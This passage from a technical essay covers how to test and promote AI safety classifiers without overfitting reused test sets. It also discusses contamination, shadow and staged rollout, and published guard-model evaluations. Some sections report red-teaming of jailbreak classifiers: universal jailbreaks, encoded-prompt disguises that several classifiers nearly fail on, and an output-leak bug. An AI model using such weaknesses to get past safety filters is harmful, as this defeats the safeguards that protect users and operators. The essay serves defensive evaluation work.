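ease.ml/ci also has an option that makes feedback free. Developers hear the verdict each time, but the first pass retires the test set. While a set is in use, every earlier verdict on it must have been "fail", so there is only one possible history at each step. The set then needs only the 63,000 labels that it would need without feedback. The drawback is that an early pass uses up the whole set, so the option works best when passes are rare.

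A safety gate that promotes a few candidates a year fits this well, except that it can return "unresolved" as well as "reject". If developers can tell the two apart, the number of possible histories grows again. The people running the test can avoid this by reporting both as "not promoted" and arranging any extra data collection themselves.

A team could also retire the test set after a second candidate passes. Dwork and colleagues show that when only a few tests can return a particular answer, few sequences of results are possible. If the team runs up to 32 tests and retires the set at the second pass, there are 528 possible candidates instead of 4.3 billion, and the formula gives about 77,000 labels.

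### The Ladder and the reusable holdout

Developers usually want a score as well as a verdict. Blum and Hardt's method, the Ladder, publishes a new submission's score only if it beats the best so far by a set margin. Otherwise, it repeats the old best score. This hides small chance differences, so developers can't build on them.

One version needs no preset margin and instead requires a submission to beat the previous best by one standard error of the paired difference. For the hypothetical candidate, that would be 0.63 points of recall.

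Blum and Hardt prove that the Ladder's worst-case error grows very slowly with the number of submissions, k. Under ordinary scoring, the error can grow as √(k/n), where n is the number of test items. They also reran 1,785 submissions from a photo-rating contest on Kaggle, a machine-learning competition website. The Ladder's ranking was almost the same as the original. That contest had little overfitting to prevent, so this result mainly shows that the Ladder does little harm to honest competitors.

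The Ladder would be useful for tracking progress between releases. It is less suitable as a promotion gate because it follows only one score, which should be recall at a matched false positive rate. Sharing a test set among teams also weakens the Ladder's protection. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the required sample grows in proportion to the number of accounts, so a company with four teams should count all their tests together.

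The reusable holdout of Dwork and colleagues works differently. Their main algorithm, Thresholdout, answers each question in these steps:

1. Calculate the model's score on the training data and on the holdout.
2. If the two are close, return the training score. This reveals almost nothing about the holdout.
3. If they differ by more than a threshold, return the holdout score with random noise added, and subtract one from a budget.
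4. Stop answering when the budget runs out.

The algorithm also adds noise to the threshold. It prevented the overfitting in the experiment with 10,000 useless features. However, the researchers had set the threshold at 4 points, so the reported accuracy could still be off by up to that much. An error that large would hide a loss beyond the hypothetical company's 3-point margin for recall outside English.

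The formal guarantee requires more test items than a safety team could collect. The paper's formula gives about 67 million for 32 questions, a budget of five and a tolerance of 3 points at 95% reliability. Dwork and colleagues note that the settings in their proof aren't meant for direct use, and their experiment succeeded with 10,000 items. A classifier team would also use up the budget quickly, because recall is usually higher on familiar training prompts than on new ones. Replacing the training score with one from a separate development set would help, and the proof would still hold.

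*The Generic Holdout* (2018) describes a method closer to a promotion gate. The method returns only yes or no, and researchers use it to confirm hypotheses they formed on other data.

### Recycling the error allowance

Dividing a 5% risk among every possible candidate is safe, but good candidates then often fail. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to make such failures less common. Jean Feng's earlier work on bio-creep, described above, assumed new test data for each proposal. The 2022 paper covers reuse of the same data when developers learn only whether each change was approved.

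The total error allowance is the maximum acceptable chance of approving any bad change over the whole series of tests. Each possible test starts with a share of it. When a change passes, its share goes to the tests that follow. In the simulations, the next test receives 80% of that share, and if it fails, the one after receives 80% of the remainder. Passing on the share doesn't raise the total risk. If the approved change was good, no false approval has happened and the allowance is still available. If it was bad, the series already contains a false approval, so later mistakes can't raise the chance of having at least one.

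Two refinements preserve more of the allowance. The first accounts for the similarity between changes tested since the last approval. In the second, developers write down in advance exactly how they would update the model if they ignored the test results. If the real changes stay close to that plan, developers have learned little from the test set and the correction can be smaller. For 15 tests, the number of candidates to correct for could fall from 32,767 towards about 15.

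Feng and colleagues first simulated a developer who tries to overfit. The original model was already the best possible, so all 50 proposed changes were unacceptable, and the test set had only 100 items. The developer changed the weight on an irrelevant variable and kept moving it in the same direction whenever a change passed. When every change was tested at the 10% level, with no correction for reusing the test set, 75% of the 400 runs had at least one false approval. By the end, the tests indicated that AUC had risen by at least 0.02, but it had fallen by 0.025 on average. All the corrected methods held the rate of false approvals at 10%.

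A second simulation measured how many good changes each method approved. The developer kept retraining on new data and could use an 800-item test set up to 15 times.

| Method | Average number of changes approved |
|---|---|
| Equal division of the allowance, no recycling | 2 |
| Recycling | 4.5 |
| Recycling, adjusted for similar changes | 5 |
| Recycling, with an update plan written in advance | 5.5 |

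The final model's AUC averaged 0.80 with the last method and 0.75 with the first. The methods ranked in the same order, but with smaller differences, when the researchers predicted dangerously low blood pressure in intensive care with a test set of 500 hospital admissions.

For a safety classifier, simple recycling is the most practical of these methods. The more advanced ones need calculations that few teams could check, and an advance plan is hard to follow when a new jailbreak can change the training data overnight. These methods protect only against the effects of reusing the test data, so someone still has to choose meaningful margins and measurements.

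### How much harm has reuse done?

In large competitions, overfitting has been much less severe than the theoretical worst case. Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019) studied over 100 Kaggle contests in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*. Competitors could check a public ranking throughout each contest, but the final ranking used a test set that the organisers scored only once. When the researchers compared the two rankings, they found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

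*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar finding by Recht and colleagues for ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs that researchers had reused for almost a decade. Models generally scored lower on newly collected photographs, but those that did better on the old set also did better on the new one. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) argues for testing AI through competitions, but it cites these studies as evidence that overfitting wasn't the main problem with shared benchmarks.

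Part of the explanation is that competing models make many of the same mistakes. Mania and colleagues compared 66 ImageNet models and found that a pair of models was either both right or both wrong on 85% of images. If their errors were independent, the figure would have been 62%. Chance tends to affect similar models' scores in similar ways, so testing another one adds little risk that a model will score well by luck. Blum and Hardt suggest that analysts' habits also protect them. Analysts who check only whether a new model is clearly better than the previous best are in effect using the Ladder.

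None of these studies tested safety classifiers, and safety test sets are often much smaller. Mania and colleagues calculate that ImageNet's 50,000 test images are enough to measure 257,397 models to within one point with 95% confidence, provided nobody adapts the models to the results. With 2,000 prompts and 90% recall, even a single classifier's score will be more than one point off about 14% of the time. Those prompts can measure fewer than 20 classifiers to within 2 points with the same 95% confidence. On the 200 prompts outside English, a single score will be more than 3 points off about a fifth of the time.

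*Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021), a paper on measuring overfitting to test data, says machine-learning test sets typically have at least 10,000 items. Mania and colleagues cite evidence that test sets with more categories are harder to overfit. ImageNet has 1,000 categories, while safety classification usually has two, harmful and harmless.

The similarity argument probably applies to a company that makes small changes to one classifier. The invented candidate and incumbent disagree on only 8% of harmful prompts, so they are even more alike than the ImageNet models. But only the candidates can adapt to the test set, because the baseline is frozen. Overfitting will therefore favour the candidate even in a paired comparison, although the newer ImageNet models, which had more chances to adapt, kept their lead on new photographs.

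Automated search is harder to judge because a program can test thousands of configurations in the time a person takes to test a few. Mania and colleagues found that the models designed by one such program, which built image classifiers, agreed on about 97.5% of test items. That similarity limits how much the search can overfit the test set. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) found that about 40% of automated searches for training settings ended with settings that performed worse on new data than ones they had already tried. That is too many to let such a search use the promotion test. Neither study covers an AI system that reads individual misses and writes new training examples, which could overfit faster than either kind of search.

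Reusing a large test set a few times, with limited feedback, therefore seems reasonable. I would be much more cautious with test sets for small language groups and severe harms, because those sets are small and developers have the most reason to study each miss.

### Keeping a sealed release set

The best protection is to separate the data developers learn from and the data used to decide promotion. Developers can use the development set as often as they like, read its prompts and run automated searches against it. They use it to choose one candidate, which the gate then tests on a sealed release set. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, recommends keeping test data in a "vault" until the end of the analysis. If noise in the development set leads the team to pick the second-best of 20 candidates, the company loses a little performance, but the gate's error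 rates stay valid.

A custodian who doesn't build candidates should hold the release set. ease.ml/ci similarly separates the integration team, which supplies the test data and sets the required reliability, from the development team. When developers aren't supposed to see the results, the system emails the results to an address they can't access. The custodian for a safety classifier would run the candidate and baselines, organise the label reviews and send the developers only the verdict.

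Testing a hosted baseline leaks the sealed prompts, because it sends them to another company. *The Leaderboard Illusion* notes that developers who connect a model to Chatbot Arena through their own service receive every test prompt sent to it. If the supplier of a hosted classifier may keep and train on the prompts it receives, the custodian should leave that classifier out of the sealed test and compare it on other data.

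The number of tests needs a limit, set before the first one. For the invented company, a budget of five tests with a total false-promotion risk of 5% would require these sets, at 80% power for each condition:

| Condition | One test | Five tests, set retired after a pass | Five tests, set kept after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall recall, true gain of 1.5 points | 2,200 | 3,600 | 5,100 |
| False positive rate, margin of 0.05 points | 25,000 | 40,000 | 57,000 |
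| Recall outside English, margin of 3 points | 690 | 1,120 | 1,590 |

The middle column tests each candidate at the 1% level. The last column tests each at about 0.16%, because five rounds of pass-or-fail feedback allow 31 possible candidates. Both columns assume that developers learn only whether each candidate passed or failed. The company should choose the middle column, since a pass leads to a release and the following months give it time to collect a new test set.

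A bare "not promoted" doesn't tell developers what to fix, so the custodian can keep a third set of similar prompts for them to read when diagnosing failures. If a candidate fails badly on child exploitation, withholding the details to protect a test set would be wrong. The custodian should show developers the missed prompts, then replace those prompts and any close variants before the next test.

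A log should record every run on the release set, including abandoned ones, with the date, the exact candidate and everyone who saw the result. Without it, a reader can't tell whether a score came from a single attempt or was the best of 20. A run counts against the budget if someone stopped it after seeing a poor score, but needn't count if it crashed before anyone saw a score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* recommends similar rules for Chatbot Arena, including permanently publishing every score and setting a public limit on private versions, such as three per company at a time.

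A test set can go to the developers once a candidate has passed it or its budget is used up. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), another textbook, suggests keeping several test sets so that each can become development data after use. The custodian then has to run the incumbent and the anchor on the replacement set.

The new set also mustn't repeat the old one. On Chatbot Arena, 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January 2025. If a retired safety set overlaps with its replacement that much, developers will be training on part of the next test. The custodian should therefore remove exact and near copies before releasing the old set.

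## Does a win on the test set hold for new prompts and live traffic?

A confidence interval describes performance on new prompts only if they resemble those in the test set. Live traffic may not, because people ask about new things, the main model changes, and attackers drop methods that no longer work. The score can also be too high if test prompts were in the training data. None of these problems widens the interval, so a candidate can pass every statistical condition in the gate and still do worse than the incumbent on live traffic.

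### Public prompts and new ones

Young tested ten classifiers on 1,445 prompts. About 1,300 came from published collections, and the other 145 were new. Many of the new prompts placed a harmful request in a professional setting, such as a business or research project. The table covers the nine classifiers for which Young compares the two groups. The recall figures are estimates from the study's totals, given as ranges because the totals don't show how each classifier did on the ten harmless prompts in the new group.

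| Classifier | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Recall, public | Recall, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard 7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 66.2% | 27.6% | 48–49% | 22–30% |
| Nemotron Safety 8B | 64.8% | 24.1% | 48–49% | 19–26% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 58–59% | 47–55% |
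| ShieldGemma 9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 32–34% | 24–32% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

For some classifiers, the drop in accuracy is misleading. Llama Guard 3 8B lost 26 points of accuracy, but its recall hardly changed. It passes nearly all harmless prompts and misses most harmful ones, so its accuracy fell when the share of harmful prompts rose from about 62% in the public group to 93% in the new one.

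Qwen3Guard's recall fell by more than 50 points on the new prompts, which is too large a drop to be explained by the margin of error of about 8 points. A company that chose it for its lead on public prompts would have got a classifier that missed about two thirds of the new attacks.

Young concludes that classifiers should be judged mainly on how well they generalise to new prompts. The drop in accuracy from the test set to new prompts is a poor measure of this, since a classifier that flagged prompts at random would have no drop. The two classifiers with the highest accuracy on new prompts, Llama Guard 3 1B and Granite Guardian 3.2 5B, also wrongly flagged about a third of the harmless prompts, compared with 9% for Qwen3Guard. A promotion gate should compare the candidate's recall on new prompts with the baseline's at the same false positive rate.

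Contamination could explain part of the drop, but Young acknowledges that the study can't prove it. The results by category suggest that the kind of prompt mattered a lot. Across all the classifiers, error rates were 9–28% on the plainly worded requests in JailbreakBench and 57% on jailbreaks collected from real users, although both sets were public. Some of the new labels are also debatable. In one new "attack", someone who claims to work for a vendor asks how to access a database, and many moderation policies have no rule against that.

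When a classifier scores lower on new prompts than on the public test set, a team can look for the cause by writing new prompts in the same style as the public ones. If the score falls on these, contamination or overfitting is the likely cause. If it falls only on new kinds of prompt, the original test was too narrow.

### Counting overlap with the training data

Even when developers check for contamination, the figure they report can hide it. Addagada gives an overlap of 0.22% between Semalith's training data and the harmless AgentHarm prompts, and zero for the other 21 tests. The 0.22% is 169 matching training rows divided by all 76,204 training rows. But the test has only 208 prompts, and the useful figure is

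share of the test affected = test prompts with a match / all test prompts.

Addagada doesn't say how many distinct test prompts were affected. The share of test prompts affected could be anywhere from 0.5%, if all 169 rows matched the same prompt, to 81%, if each matched a different one.

Semalith made no false positives on this test. In the worst case, only 39 unaffected prompts would remain, and the upper limit on the false positive rate would rise from 1.8% to about 9%. Matching rows labelled harmless would teach the classifier to pass the test prompts, while those labelled as attacks would make it more likely to flag them.

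Even a small amount of contamination can raise a score by more than the gain a gate is meant to detect. In an experiment with an earlier version of Semalith, adding HEx-PHI prompts to the training data raised recall by 3.7 points, more than twice the invented candidate's gain. Addagada left those prompts out of later versions because the test uses them too.

The simplest remedy is to remove every test prompt that has a match in the training data, then rescore the candidate and all the baselines. Exact matching misses paraphrases and translations. Frozen baselines can be contaminated as well, which makes them too hard to beat, and outsiders often can't check for this because the training data is private. *TRACE* reports that 13 of its 18 classifiers were trained at least partly on in-house data.

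Prompts written after the team finished training the candidate are safer to test on, because neither the candidate nor a frozen baseline can have been trained on them.

### One kind of disguise

TRACE, from August 2026, tested 18 classifiers on 1,993 prompts in English and Chinese. The harmful prompts cover ten attack strategies. All prompts came from public datasets, so TRACE doesn't test performance on new ones, but it shows how an overall score can hide a serious weakness. The table compares F1 on all prompts with F1 on those disguised by encoding the text.

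| Classifier | F1, all prompts | F1, encoded prompts |
|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard 8B | 91.2% | 4.6% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 88.4% | 43.5% |
| YuFeng-XGuard 8B | 88.3% | 48.4% |
| WildGuard 7B | 86.4% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 73.1% | 55.0% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 60.5% | 47.3% |

PolyGuard had the highest score overall but almost the lowest on encoded prompts. Llama Guard 3 had the highest score on encoded prompts, but it was still unimpressive. Both sizes of ShieldGemma scored 47.3% on this group, probably because they flagged everything. If so, a classifier can get that score without telling harmful prompts from harmless ones, and YuFeng-XGuard scored only 1 point higher. The group is probably small, perhaps a hundred or so harmful prompts, and the scores have no confidence intervals. The order of the classifiers in the middle could easily be due to chance, though PolyGuard's drop is too large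 for that.

TRACE took its harmful prompts from the S-Eval dataset and its harmless ones from WildChat, so a classifier could do well partly by recognising the style of each source. One classifier, Octopus, had been trained on S-Eval, although ten others still scored higher on the prompts.

A win on requests may not hold for other kinds of text. WildGuard's F1 was 86.4% on requests but 59.6% on the reasoning that models write before answering. If the candidate will screen answers or reasoning, the test set has to include them.

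A classifier's results also depend on the test setup. In TRACE, ShieldGemma blocked far too many harmless prompts, while in Young's study it passed about 95% of harmless prompts and missed most harmful ones. The two studies used different prompts and different code to run the model, so neither result reliably predicts how ShieldGemma would behave in a particular company's service.

### Two generations of Constitutional Classifiers

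Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are the best-documented case of a company replacing one safety classifier with another. They block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They are named after the "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content that Anthropic uses to generate training data.

*Constitutional Classifiers* reports that 86% of 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak attempts succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet without classifiers, compared with 4.4% with the first classifier system. That system increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%.

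For the 2026 system, Cunningham and colleagues report a refusal rate of 0.05% on production traffic and a 40-fold reduction in computation compared with a baseline classifier. Testers spent over 1,700 hours trying to break the system and found one serious weakness. Few of these figures compare the two generations on the same test, although together they suggest a large improvement on every measure.

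| Comparison | Same test or traffic? | Uncertainty reported |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak success, 86% without classifiers and 4.4% with the first system | Yes | 95% intervals |
| Refusals, 0.38 points higher with the first system | Yes | 95% intervals; not significant |
| Refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05% | No | None |
| Computing, 40 times lower | Compared with an intermediate system | None |
| Serious weaknesses, from 13 in 695,000 attempts to 1 in 198,000 | No; questions, rewards and main models changed | None |

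The fall from 86% to 4.4% is far too large to be due to chance. It may slightly overstate the improvement, because the team chose the thresholds that caught the most attempts in its jailbreak dataset, which apparently included the test attempts. The 2026 paper doesn't report the new system's result on those attempts, so nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether it would be below 4.4%.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the two rates were measured differently. The 0.38% was an increase over a model with no classifiers, measured on 5,000 conversations with a system that covered only chemical weapons. The 0.05% is the share of all traffic that the new system flagged in a month on a different main model. Cunningham and colleagues built their own version of the older design, which refused 0.073% of production traffic,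 and the drop from that rate is about a third. Even this comparison uses different main models and periods.

The new system is 40 times cheaper to run than an intermediate system that cost 50% more than the older design. It is about 29 times cheaper than the older design. This is the clearest improvement, because no plausible measurement error could explain a difference that large.

The evidence on resistance to attack is weaker. If the old and new systems had the same true rate of serious weaknesses, the new one would do at least this well about 15% of the time by chance. That calculation treats attempts as independent, but testers usually try many variations of one idea, so the real uncertainty is greater. The new system is probably harder to break, since Anthropic designed it to stop attacks that had worked on the old one. To prove this, testers would have had to attack both systems in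 the same period, with the same questions and rewards.

### What red-teaming can decide

Red-teaming, in which people try to break a system before real attackers do, can reveal failures that a fixed test set misses. In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to spend a week looking for a universal jailbreak of its first system, meaning a single method that gets detailed answers to all eight forbidden questions. The 339 participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours trying. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The system had blocked over 95% of the automated attempts, but that figure did not measure how long it would withstand people who could adapt.

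Testers have to attack the actual candidate. They spent more than 3,000 hours attacking an earlier prototype without finding a universal jailbreak, but that prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so Anthropic couldn't have released it. Its resistance was weak evidence about the later version, which refused far less. Testers should also attack the complete service. One apparent universal jailbreak of the prototype turned out to be a software fault that let users see up to 128 tokens (word fragments) after the classifier had flagged the answer.

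The number of weaknesses found depends heavily on who tests the system. Cunningham and colleagues' paid testers found no universal jailbreak for an intermediate system, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

Serious weaknesses are also too rare for red-teaming to show reliably that one classifier is better. Testers would need about 1.9 million attempts on each classifier to have an 80% chance of showing that a candidate halves the rate found for Anthropic's older design. Red-teaming is more useful for finding reasons to stop a release. If testers find a method that reliably gets weapons instructions past the candidate but not past the incumbent, the company should hold the candidate, however well it performs on ordinary prompts.

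### Running the candidate silently

In a silent trial (the shadow deployment mentioned earlier), both classifiers run on the same live traffic but only the incumbent can block anything, so the team can make a paired comparison without exposing users to the candidate's mistakes. The team can also measure latency under real load and find outputs that the parser can't process.

The flag rate is an upper limit on the rate of wrongful blocks. If the candidate flags 0.05% of traffic, it can't wrongly block more than 0.05%, even if every flag is a mistake. In a million requests that is 500 flags, few enough for people to review them all and count the mistakes.

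Nobody can work out recall from the same figure. The flag rate is

flag rate = b × recall + (1 − b) × false positive rate,

where b is the base rate. Suppose 1,000 of the million requests are harmful. If all 500 flags are correct, recall is 50%, and if all of them are wrong, recall is zero. If only 400 requests are harmful, recall could be 100%. Anthropic's month-long trial therefore shows that the 2026 system would disturb few users, but it gives no estimate of how many harmful requests the system missed.

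Labelling a random sample of the unflagged requests would give an estimate of recall, but the sample would have to be very large. About one in every 10,000 requests that the hypothetical incumbent passes is harmful, so reviewers would have to read about a million to find 100 misses. They can find more by sampling heavily from requests that scored just below the threshold, and then weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling. But a well-disguised attack may get a very low score, so the estimate will remain uncertain.

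Labelling only the disagreements, as described earlier, takes less work and still shows which classifier is better on current traffic. The number of disagreements is useful even before anyone labels them. If the invented candidate and incumbent disagree on 5,000 requests in a million, rather than the roughly 1,300 expected from the test results, the test set doesn't represent live traffic well, and the team should find out why before releasing the candidate.

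If a candidate screens answers, a silent trial can't test it on requests the incumbent blocks, because the main model never answers them. The trial also can't show how attackers would adapt to the candidate, because they respond only to the classifier that blocks them.

### Staged release and rollback

In a staged release, the candidate's decisions take effect on a small share of live traffic, perhaps 1%, and that share grows in steps if nothing goes wrong. This is ordinary software practice applied to a classifier, and the numbers here are the invented company's.

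The company should split traffic by account. If it assigned each request at random, an attacker could resend a blocked request until it reached the weaker classifier. Attackers can still open several accounts, so the first stage should be short for a service that guards against grave harms.

On a typical day, 1% of the company's traffic contains 200,000 harmless requests and 200 harmful ones. The incumbent would flag about 580 of them and the candidate about 623. Chance alone would typically move the candidate's count by about 25, so one day isn't enough to confirm the difference. Over a week, the difference would grow to about 300 flags, while chance would typically move the candidate's count by about 66. The real variation would be somewhat larger, because requests from the same account tend to be alike.

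Before the first stage, the team should write down what will trigger a rollback, such as a flag rate above 0.4%, a doubling of complaints, or any confirmed miss in a serious category that the incumbent would have caught. The team should also keep the incumbent running with its old threshold and parser, and practise switching back to it.

Rolling back a classifier protects users much better from false positives than from misses. People quickly complain about wrongful refusals, and the company can restore their access. A missed request for weapons instructions may never be discovered, and rolling back can't retract the answer. For serious categories of harm, most of the evidence therefore has to come before release.

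### Fresh tests beside frozen baselines

A team can add new prompts to the promotion test and still compare candidates against the same baselines, because it can run the frozen models on any prompt. Each round can use a fixed test set to check that the candidate still blocks old attacks, and a fresh set, collected after training ends, to check that it can handle new ones. The team runs the candidate and the baselines on both sets.

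Suppose a frozen baseline has 84% recall on the fresh prompts in March and 70% on those in June. The baseline hasn't changed, so the June prompts are harder. A March candidate with 87% recall and a June candidate with 74% have similar leads over the baseline, 3 and 4 points, so it would be a mistake to compare their recall directly.

Attacks developed against the incumbent favour the candidate. In the extreme case, testers keep only the prompts that get past the incumbent, so its recall on them is zero. Replaying old attacks creates the same problem. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers took attacks recorded against the prototype and ran them on their improved system. The attacks succeeded less often, but *Constitutional Classifiers* warns that the result may not be representative because nobody had targeted the new system.

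Putting equal effort into attacking each classifier makes the comparison fair only if the team also keeps every attempt, successful or not, and runs both classifiers on all of them.

| Attempts | Incumbent catches | Candidate catches |
|---|---|---|
| 200 developed against the incumbent | 120 | 170 |
| 200 developed against the candidate | 165 | 130 |
| All 400 | 285 | 300 |

Based on the first row alone, the candidate seems to gain 25 points of recall, but across all 400 attempts it gains about 4. Before claiming even that smaller gain, the team would have to account for related attempts by the same tester.

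The first row is still informative because real attackers have spent months learning to get past the incumbent. A gain on those attacks is roughly what users would get on the day of release, though it will shrink as attackers adapt to the candidate. The gate should require the candidate to perform well on the full set. The report should also include the 25-point gain, which could support an urgent release if people are already using those attacks.

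Attacking every baseline with equal effort would take a lot of work, and some suppliers don't allow it. Young left out commercial services, including OpenAI's, because their terms restrict adversarial testing. It is usually enough to have testers attack the candidate and the incumbent, and to run the other baselines on new prompts that nobody developed against a particular classifier.
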